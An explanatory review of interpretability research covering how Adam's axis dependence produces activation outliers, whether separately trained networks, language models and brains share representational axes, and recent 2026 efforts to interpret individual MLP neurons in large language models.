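An *optimizer* is the rule that training uses to change the weights. It starts from the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small constant η and subtracts the result from the weights.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient. It then changes the weight by

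−η · m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients relatively large steps. On the first step, after a standard correction for starting both averages at zero, m is the gradient and √v is its absolute value. Every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by almost exactly η.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1).

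1. On the original axes, gradient descent moves the weights by −η(3, 1), and Adam moves them by −η(1, 1).
2. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient has coordinates (2.83, −1.41).
3. On these axes, gradient descent moves the weights by −η(2.83, −1.41), and Adam moves them by −η(1, −1).
4. Back on the original axes, the gradient descent step is still −η(3, 1), but the Adam step is now −η(1.41, 0).

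Adam gives a different answer when we rotate the weights because it squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring then rotating isn't the same as rotating then squaring. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, points out that Adam is unaffected if we only reorder the weights or flip their signs.

This affects the residual stream because each row of a writing matrix W produces one of the stream's coordinates. Rotating the stream changes W to RW and its gradient G to RG. One step of gradient descent then gives

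RW − ηRG = R(W − ηG),

which is the rotated version of the original result. Two networks that start as rotated copies of each other therefore remain so throughout training. If the initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, gradient descent has no reason to favour the stream's own axes. Adam doesn't preserve this relationship, so the two networks can end up computing different functions.

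Singh demonstrated this with attention heads. A head compares two positions in a text by taking the inner product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector, which stays the same if we rotate both vectors the same way. Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two networks in each pair started out computing the same function and saw the same data in the same order, but one had rotated query and key weights.

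With Adam, the outputs of the rotated pairs differed after one step by about 10,000 times as much as those of a pair that differed only by tiny random changes to the weights. By the end of training, the matrices that determine how the heads compare positions differed by 56 percent. With gradient descent, or with a version of Adam that uses one shared value of v for all weights, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the tiny random changes would allow. The divergence therefore comes from scaling each weight separately, not from adaptive step sizes in general.

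Dependence on the axes explains only part of Adam's behaviour. Singh also compared optimizers on recovering a 40-by-40 matrix from incomplete measurements. The average error was 0.57 with Adam and 0.20 with the shared-v version. A third version kept separate values of v for different rows but removed the dependence on the axes, and its error was 0.46. By this measure, the dependence on the axes accounts for about 30 percent of the gap between Adam and the shared-v version.

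### Does another optimizer remove the outliers?

The most direct test is to train the same language model with Adam and with gradient descent. In a model with 12 million weights trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent and momentum, which averages recent gradients without scaling each weight's gradient separately. Both models reached the same loss, but gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers in that model, although the slow training makes the test hard to repeat at large scale.

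Other optimizers mostly avoid this drawback. OrthoAdam, from *From Attention to Activation* (2024), rotates the gradients before applying Adam's scaling. Together with a change that stops attention heads from concentrating on the first token, it reduced activation kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1, close to the Gaussian value of 3.

According to Singh, *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found in experiments that Adam trains transformers less well when the weight space is randomly rotated. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models did as well as the originals, but their method rotated activations, and Adam still scaled each layer's weights as usual.

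Muon, a newer optimizer, is symmetric under rotations by design. It factors the whole averaged gradient of each weight matrix into UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains the sizes of the change along them. It then sets all the nonzero sizes to 1, which leaves UVᵀ. If a rotation R turns the gradient into RUΣVᵀ, the update becomes RUVᵀ, which is the original update rotated by R.

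In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined Muon with two changes to the architecture. One gives the normalisation a single learned scale. The other adds a learned matrix that takes large values in the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the stream) and spreads them across many coordinates. They compared several recipes on models with 1.4 billion weights.

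| Optimizer and architecture | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, but Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 |
| Muon, but Adam for the embeddings, with both architectural changes | 0.04 |

Using Adam only for the embeddings brought back most of the outliers. But excess kurtosis was still 361 with Muon throughout, so Adam can't fully explain them. Recipes with only one of the architectural changes had excess kurtosis of 67 and 703. The full recipe stayed free of outliers over a trillion tokens of training. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that this final result doesn't isolate the optimizer's effect, since the architecture changed too.

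Bobby He and colleagues varied the optimizer and the architecture separately in models with 125 million weights. They compared AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with SOAP, which applies AdamW along axes computed from the gradients. They also designed a transformer without the usual normalisation layers. Their kurtosis measure is 1 if every coordinate has the same typical size, and can rise as high as the number of coordinates.

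| Architecture | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Usual normalisation | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Without the usual normalisation | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Both changes reduced the outliers, and together they nearly eliminated them. Elhage and colleagues' normalisation experiment changed the type of normalisation but never removed it, so its result doesn't contradict this one. Increasing ε in AdamW, which makes its scaling less uneven, also reduced outliers in many of He and colleagues' experiments.

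He and colleagues also derived an equation that suggests why normalisation matters. It relates the unevenness of the coordinates, plus the correlations between them, to how similar the network's activation vectors are for different inputs. Suppose every input produces nearly the same vector, (5, 5). The two coordinates are equally large, so the kurtosis measure is 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the vector becomes (7.07, 0) and the measure rises to 2, its maximum for two coordinates.

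A shared vector like this can therefore appear as one large outlier or as several moderate values, depending on the axes. In He and colleagues' models, the layers with the most extreme outliers also had the most similar activation vectors. Normalisation may encourage a large shared vector, and Adam may concentrate it in a few coordinates, but their equation doesn't prove this.

Some results fit the Adam explanation less well. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimizers and measured the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median one in each activation vector. Muon gave the lowest ratio, as expected. Shampoo gave the highest, even though Singh shows that it is symmetric under rotations. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) also proves that, for a Shampoo-type optimizer, rotating a network's inputs only rotates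 the first layer's weights.

He and colleagues had found that Shampoo-like training reduces outliers. The results may differ because Vlassis and colleagues measured near the end of the network, where He and colleagues rarely saw the most extreme outliers. Higher learning rates also produced larger ratios with every optimizer that Vlassis and colleagues tried.

### Large coordinates need not be meaningful

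Outliers are evidence that training treats the stream's axes differently, but a large coordinate doesn't necessarily represent a concept. *Outlier Suppression* (2022) reports that outliers gather in the same few coordinates and are most extreme for commas and the special tokens that separate pieces of text, both of which carry little meaning of their own.

A large coordinate can instead control the scale of the others. RMSNorm without learned scales leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (20, 1, 1, 1) into roughly (2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so the outlier makes the other coordinates ten times smaller. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that transformers need this kind of rescaling, but not necessarily through large activations. When the researchers added a learned gate that could do the rescaling, activations stayed small throughout training. In another design, the large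 values moved from the activations into the learned parameters.

Researchers have also linked outliers to *attention sinks*, in which attention heads focus heavily on the first token or other tokens with little meaning. But Park and colleagues found attention sinks in their outlier-free model, so these sinks can form without outliers.

The size of the outliers doesn't reliably show how much they will hurt a model when its activations are rounded to a few bits. Engineers round activations to save memory and computation, and outliers make this harder. Vlassis and colleagues used different optimizers to train models with 760 million weights to the same loss, then rounded the models' weights and activations to 4 bits. The model trained with Shampoo had the largest outlier ratios but averaged 59.3 percent on three benchmarks, while the model trained with Muon had the smallest and averaged 50.0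 percent.

An optimizer's behavior can also depend on axes that don't carry large values. Singh detected Adam's dependence on the axes of query and key vectors by comparing what rotated copies learned, a test that works even when no coordinate is an outlier. Measuring kurtosis could miss this kind of effect.

To tell whether a special axis has a meaning, researchers must separately test what it responds to. In the photograph autoencoders, Bird found one special axis that seemed to separate scenes with sky or water from woodland, and another that seemed to separate vehicles from pets. But Bird picked these examples by hand, and some of the other special axes showed no such pattern.

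## Do separately trained networks settle on the same axes?

The activation functions in Bird's autoencoders made some axes special within each network, but two networks could still use their special axes for quite different things. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams contrast two hypotheses. Under the *arbitrary basis hypothesis*, networks trained separately on similar data arrange their activations in similar shapes, but with randomly rotated axes. Under the *convergent basis hypothesis*, their individual units also respond to similar things.

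### Why common similarity measures don't help

Most measures of similarity between networks ignore rotation. Suppose X and Y hold two networks' activations, with one row per input and one column per unit. After centring and rescaling both, the *Procrustes distance* between them is

min ‖X − YQ‖,

where the minimum runs over every rotation Q (with or without a flip). If we rotate Y first, a different Q undoes that rotation and the distance stays the same. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances between inputs, is equally unaffected. Linear regression from one network to the other also allows stretching and skewing.

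Khosla and Williams show that such measures can miss a change of axes, using AlexNet, an image classifier whose first layer has 64 filters, many of them edge detectors. Applying a random rotation to the filters leaves hardly any recognisable edge detectors, but the Procrustes distance between the original and rotated layers is still zero.

### The rotation test

A test for shared axes must be sensitive to rotation but not to the order of the units. De Varda and colleagues use a five-step version.

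1. Present the same inputs to both systems and record the activations of every unit.
2. On a training set of inputs, match each unit in system Y to the unit in system X that correlates with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively.
3. Keep these matches and compute each pair's correlation on held-out inputs. The average is the alignment score. Choosing the best of several hundred units produces some high correlations by luck, and the held-out inputs correct for this.
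4. Rotate X part of the way towards a random set of axes, then repeat steps 2 and 3. A fraction α sets the amount of rotation, from 0 for the original or *native* axes to 1 for the full random rotation.
5. Check whether the score falls as α grows.

If X's axes are arbitrary relative to Y's, rotating them makes no difference on average.

For example, suppose two networks each have one unit for dogs and one for cars, uncorrelated and with equal variance. The native score is 1. If we rotate one network by an angle θ of up to 45 degrees, each unit's best match has a correlation of cos θ, so the score falls to 0.87 at 30 degrees and 0.71 at 45. Past 45 degrees it rises again, because a 90-degree rotation only swaps the units and flips a sign. With 768 such units, a random rotation almost never comes close to a swap, and the score drops to about 0.12.

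The matching rule in step 2 allows several units in Y to share a partner in X. Khosla and Williams point out that this makes wide networks look similar to everything. In their example, two three-unit networks have nothing in common, but both match a six-unit network perfectly because it contains copies of all their units. Their soft matching score gives every unit in a network an equal share of the total weight and requires all of it to be matched, so each small network scores 0.5 against the large one. De Varda's simpler rule is less of a problem when comparing native with rotated axes, since rotation doesn't change a network's width.

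### Image networks

Khosla and Williams applied the test with soft matching to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Alignment fell steadily with rotation in both early and late layers. It also fell with rotation when the two networks had different architectures, and when one was trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

Brown and colleagues got less encouraging results. Their separately trained networks matched poorly, and making the networks up to 32 times wider barely changed this. Except in the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones did.

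Earlier studies had suggested that wide networks settle on the same axes, because researchers could reorder the units of two wide networks, average their weights and still get a fairly accurate network. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging did less damage in wider networks even without reordering, including when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise well, which could explain much of the earlier result.

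The two findings are compatible because Brown's team compared trained networks with untrained ones, whereas Khosla and Williams compared native axes with rotated ones. Untrained networks could match well because their units all respond to a few broad properties, such as brightness, that almost any set of axes would pick up. Trained networks could match less well overall and still share more of their particular axes.

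A network's early layers also seem to help determine which of the many suitable sets of axes its later layers use. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the rest from scratch, the two networks' units matched much better. This worked for a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested whether some axes are better for the task than others. They trained 180 image classifiers to either match or avoid a reference network's units in a given layer. The matching networks classified images more accurately for every layer tested, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. However, the study's alignment score also depends on the overall shape of the activations, so penalising alignment may have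 pushed networks away from useful information as well as from useful axes.

### Brains and networks for vision and hearing

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to brains. They found consistent axes across people, across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. The full study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

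The networks developed these axes without human input about which categories matter. Khosla and colleagues also report that with these axes, fewer neurons need to be active, later stages need less wiring, and the system generalises better under biologically realistic constraints.

### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the test to the residual stream of 12 language models from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Pythia and Mamba. (Mamba isn't a transformer, but its layers also add to a running vector.) They gave the models 627 sentences and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, leaving out the first token, and also the last if it was punctuation or a special token. These tokens often had enormous activations that inflated the results.

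The comparison paired Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The average alignment was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027, and it was positive for all 12 pairs. The two Pythia-160M models had the highest native alignment, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as for the other pairs.

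The researchers also compared each model with functional MRI brain scans of people reading the same sentences. Functional MRI measures blood flow in small volumes called *voxels*, each containing a very large number of neurons. They tried to predict each of the most reliable voxels in the brain's language network from a single model unit.

| Experiment | Native axes | Random rotation | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
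| 384 sentences, 8 people | 0.065 | 0.054 | 17% |
| 243 sentences, 6 people | 0.071 | 0.052 | 27% |

All 12 models did worse after rotation in both experiments. But the second experiment's result became marginal when the researchers matched only positively correlated units, as Khosla's team had done. The researchers attribute this to GPT-2 XL, whose late-layer units all rise and fall together.

Noise explains only part of why the correlations are very low. The selected voxels' responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.089 in the first experiment and 0.131 in the second. But averaging three sessions reduces the noise enough that a perfect model could reach a correlation of around 0.5, so no single unit predicts much of a voxel's response on any of these axes.

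### Do the axes match linguistic features?

Networks can share axes that mean nothing to people, so de Varda and colleagues repeated the test with linguistic features as the target. They also searched for the rotation that scored highest on training data, then scored it on held-out data.

| Feature | Native minus random | Models with a positive difference | Score with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
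| Correct or incorrect endings on made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentences (12 types) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Correct or incorrect categories, such as caterpillars as "insects" or "gems" | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Ratings of how strongly a word relates to six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Ratings of a word's pleasantness, intensity and sense of control | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

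The native axes beat random ones on average for every feature, but they fell far short of the best rotation. The paper calls such axes *partially canonical*.

A single rotation fitted to all these features at once did about as well as a separate rotation for each. This is less surprising given that the features amount to 23 targets and even the smallest models have 768 axes, which leaves ample room for one rotation to accommodate them all. The rotation was also fitted using labelled examples, which played no part in how training set the native axes.

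The gap was smaller for the brain data. In the first experiment, alignment across all voxels in the language network was 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for the native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation found. In the second, the values were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both, the native axes were about a third of the way from random to best. The rotation was fitted on only a few hundred sentences, so a better one may well exist.

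The native axes also allow sparser readouts. When the researchers fitted linear predictors of each feature, using all the units in a layer, the weights were concentrated on fewer units than after random rotation. They suggest this could reduce interference between features. But they fitted these predictors themselves, so the result doesn't show that the model's later layers read the features from only a few units.

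### The difference grows during training

To find out when shared axes appear, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points in training. The models ranged from 14 million to 410 million weights, and those in each pair differed only in their random seed. Before training, native axes scored an average of 0.003 higher than random ones, which was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the difference was 0.014. Most of the increase came after about 60 billion tokens, and the difference was still growing when training stopped.

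In all but the smallest models, however, overall alignment (native, random and best) peaked early, then fell and only partly recovered. In the two largest sizes, RSA similarity rose throughout training while unit-by-unit alignment dropped. Looking only at the native score would therefore have made the axes appear to be diverging, much as in Brown's comparison of trained and untrained networks.

It isn't clear why the axes of the residual stream should converge across networks. *Contravariance* is the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should resemble one another. Yamins and Nayebi prove in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) that minimal networks that solve the same hard tasks have closely related representations. According to de Varda and colleagues, the theory extends to single units only if a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which isn't the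 case in the residual stream. They suggest that the Adam optimizer may contribute, or that stream coordinates inherit their behaviour from a few MLP neurons.

### What does "partially canonical" mean?

By this definition, any set of axes that does better than random rotations but worse than the best one is partially canonical, so the term covers both small and large effects. The p-value of 0.0005 for the model comparison doesn't measure the size of the effect either. With 12 pairs, the test gives 2/2¹², or about 0.0005, whenever all the differences have the same sign, whether the drop in every pair is 0.002 or 0.2.

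All 12 pairs, out of 78 possible among the 13 trained models, also include Pythia-160M, so they don't directly show that, say, GPT-2 and Qwen 3 share axes. The brain and feature comparisons help here because they test each model separately.

A correlation of 0.27 explains about 7 percent of the variance, and a correlation of 0.25 about 6 percent. Most of the alignment remains after a random rotation, whereas almost none does in the example with 768 uncorrelated units. The remaining alignment probably reflects a few broad differences between sentences that affect many units at once. A score of 0.27 therefore doesn't mean that 27 percent of the axes are shared.

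The average could also hide large differences between units. An average difference of 0.021 would result if 5 percent of units matched 0.42 better on the native axes and the rest no better, or if every unit matched slightly better. A few coordinates would be well worth studying individually in the first case, but hardly any would be in the second.

Two networks can represent the same features even when their units align poorly, because superposition can mix those features differently in each network's units. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) give simple examples in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. If a unit in one network represents a single feature and a unit in another mixes that feature equally with two others, the correlation between the units is at most 1/√3, or about 0.58, when the features are uncorrelated. If one network's units pair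 the features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while the other's pair them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, even the best matches have a correlation of only 0.5.

Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently. Comparing sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons greatly increased alignment for networks with 16 or 32 neurons, but reduced it for those with 8, perhaps because they shared fewer features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) likewise describes alignment scores as depending on both what two systems represent and how they arrange it across neurons. Language models may therefore share many more features than a score of 0.27 suggests, although they would still arrange them along different axes.

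De Varda and colleagues report that native axes come much closer to the best rotation in vision networks and the sensory cortex than in language models. They suggest that language may require the same units to represent many kinds of information at once. But convolutional networks, unlike the residual stream, usually apply a nonlinear function to each unit, so the difference could come from the type of layer instead. Running the same test on the MLP neurons of language models would help separate these explanations.

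## Can a language model be read neuron by neuron?

MLP neurons are better candidates for meaningful axes than residual stream coordinates, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. But for several years, most researchers studying the internals of language models avoided interpreting single neurons.

One reason for doubt was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The first results from language models looked even worse. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) scored neurons of a small one-layer transformer on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That same year, OpenAI used an automated method to describe neurons and found only about 1.7 percent of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure. *Towards Monosemanticity* concluded that the neuron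 is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on interpreting neurons too early. They based this on new measurements and on a different idea of what it means to understand a neuron.

### What a neuron computes in current models

Many current language models use *gated* neurons. Each neuron has two input directions, g and u, and one output direction, w. If x is the vector that the MLP block receives, the neuron's activation is

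a = Swish(g·x) × (u·x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If g·x is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u·x is 2 and about −5.7 when u·x is −2. If g·x is −3 and u·x is 2, the activation is only about −0.3.

A gated neuron can therefore add w in some contexts and subtract it in others. Researchers often interpret these two *poles* separately. This makes neurons look more specialized, because a neuron that is strongly positive for one topic and strongly negative for another counts as two poles, each tied to one topic.

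### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

A *circuit* is a set of units inside a network that together produce some behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits made of neurons need more units than circuits made of SAE features, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Their main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher score than "has", and the difference between the two scores measures the strength of its preference.

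To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average value. Suppose the difference in scores is 4 in the full model, 0 when every unit is fixed, and 3.8 when only the circuit works normally. The circuit's *faithfulness* is then 3.8/4, or 0.95. They also fixed the circuit's units and let everything else work normally. If the circuit contains everything that matters for the task, the difference should fall to about 0.

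Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used a weak baseline, the coordinates of the MLP block's output, instead of the block's neurons. Those coordinates aren't a privileged basis, and circuits built from them needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from neurons.

Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better way of choosing neurons. Their method, RelP, replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the given input. It then estimates a neuron's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the score. With RelP, about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect results, and SAE circuits were no sparser.

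The team also looked at what such neurons do when the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" RelP picked out 257 neurons, and the team selected 23 of them with clear descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Changing the activations of one group at a time changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

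This is good evidence that some neurons have a clear role, but it provides little evidence about the other 234. The connections are also far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80 percent faithfulness on the agreement task. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

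### Did researchers misread the early examples?

Nick Cammarata helped build the original case against neurons by co-discovering the first circuit that researchers described as superposition and by founding the OpenAI project. Cammarata (2026) now argues in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that both lines of evidence were misleading.

In a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in an image classifier in 2019, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

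The classifier, InceptionV1, also had a last layer in which almost no neurons were interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to its architecture. After changes that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts instead of combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one had several.

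Superposition would predict something different, since in Elhage and colleagues' toy models, networks that had too few dimensions stored unrelated features together. But the features in the basic toy models were independent, so those networks had no related features to merge. Real concepts are related, and merging them may well be more efficient.

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron that responds to one pattern comes to respond to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these responses were unrelated.

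Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The 90 percent figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1.7 percent, because the models, tools and criteria all changed.

Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its seemingly unrelated responses turned out to predict that the next word was "boat". The audit tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

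Such corrections are reasonable individually, but the claim becomes hard to refute if researchers look for a hidden connection only after a neuron appears to serve several functions. People can also find a theme in many random collections of text. In a stronger test, researchers would fix the rules beforehand and have raters judge neurons and random directions without knowing which was which.

### How many neurons does one prediction need?

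A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. For every token and layer, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent.

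If the loss was originally 2 (in natural-log units), for example, a 2.9 percent rise would lower the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token from 13.5 to 12.8 percent. That drop is noticeable but small, given how many activations the researchers removed.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests whether this result holds across 23 open models. It measures how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. In all four families of *dense* models, which have no router, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

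| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, which suggests that individual neurons become more selective in larger models. But the number of neurons in that share matters more for accounting for a whole prediction, and nobody can read 286,000 neuron descriptions for every token.

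These counts probably overstate how many neurons a prediction depends on, because the test keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, which aren't always the ones that affect the output most. Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect and needed only about 200, although for one narrow grammatical choice rather than all the model's predictions.

inneratom-ai also notes that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. If we count its neurons, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share down to 12 percent for the same rise in loss, which is still sparse.

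### Does the router make neurons look cleaner?

Suppose a neuron would respond to "bank" both in texts about finance and in texts about rivers. If the router sends only the financial texts to that neuron's expert, the neuron will seem to have a single meaning.

inneratom-ai looked for this effect in two mixture-of-experts models. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the team grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those two models therefore seems to come from sorting the tokens. The team hasn't repeated the check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

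The same problem affects the most direct comparison of expert and dense neurons. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they trained a classifier on only the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept. If the classifier can recognise the concept from one neuron, that neuron tracks it closely.

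Expert neurons beat dense ones, and the gap was largest at k = 1. The advantage was greater when the router used a smaller fraction of the experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 percent of its experts for each token, had cleaner neurons than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25 percent. A mixture-of-experts model from the OLMo family also beat a dense OLMo model with seven times as many active weights, so total size doesn't explain the result.

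However, Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, and they acknowledge that the router was already a coarse filter. They also reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept. A model with many experts offers more candidates, each tested on fewer tokens, so some could score well by luck.

Anyone reading a particular mixture-of-experts model can use the router's sorting, because an expert's neurons never process the tokens that the router sends elsewhere. But the result gives less reason to expect clean neurons in dense models, which have no router. Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar. If a controlled comparison confirmed this, the router would be less important.

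### Can a description predict a neuron?

Sparse neurons could still be impossible to describe. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. This approach can group inputs that look unrelated if the model uses the neuron in the same way for all of them.

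The researchers then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions, which they tested in three ways.

- **Detection.** A language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron was highly active. Removing the neuron damages the network's predictions, and putting in the simulated values repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired.
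- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write new text. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy to pass. Suppose a neuron fires only for Denver, but its description is "places in Colorado". The description would separate the neuron's passages from random ones, and only near misses, such as passages about Boulder, would reveal the error. Simulation is harder to pass because it requires predicting the right activation strength at the right token. The simulation test covers only strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at these activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

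Neuron descriptions that work on ordinary text may not work on unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that researchers want interpretability partly to explain surprising behaviour in new situations. It suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, and on sequences whose rule the model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

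### Reading what a neuron writes

Most neuron descriptions summarise the texts that make a neuron fire, so a different set of texts can produce a different description. A neuron's output direction w is part of the model's weights and doesn't depend on the texts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore looks at what a neuron adds to the stream as well as what activates it.

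One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which the neuron's automatic description doesn't mention.

Shone and Dunlap translate output directions into words with the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens estimates how a small change in the stream at one layer affects which words the model is likely to produce.

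1. Take the stream vector h at layer ℓ and position t in a text. Compute the Jacobian (the table of derivatives) that links h to the final stream vector at position t or any later position t′.
2. Average these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

   J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

3. Multiply the vector of interest by J_ℓ. For a neuron, this vector is w, or −w for its negative pole.
4. Normalise the result and multiply it by the model's own output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The tokens with the highest scores describe the vector.

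The averaging removes effects that depend on context. If a direction raises the score of "Texas" by 2 in every context, its average effect is 2. If it raises the score by 4 in half the contexts and lowers it by 4 in the other half, its average effect is 0.

An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies the output matrix directly to the vector. This works only if a direction means the same thing in the middle layers as in the final layer.

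The basic J-lens describes vectors only with single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to write. Its readings are also mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that gradients from some positions are very noisy and corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and gives little weight to the groups that produce poor readings.

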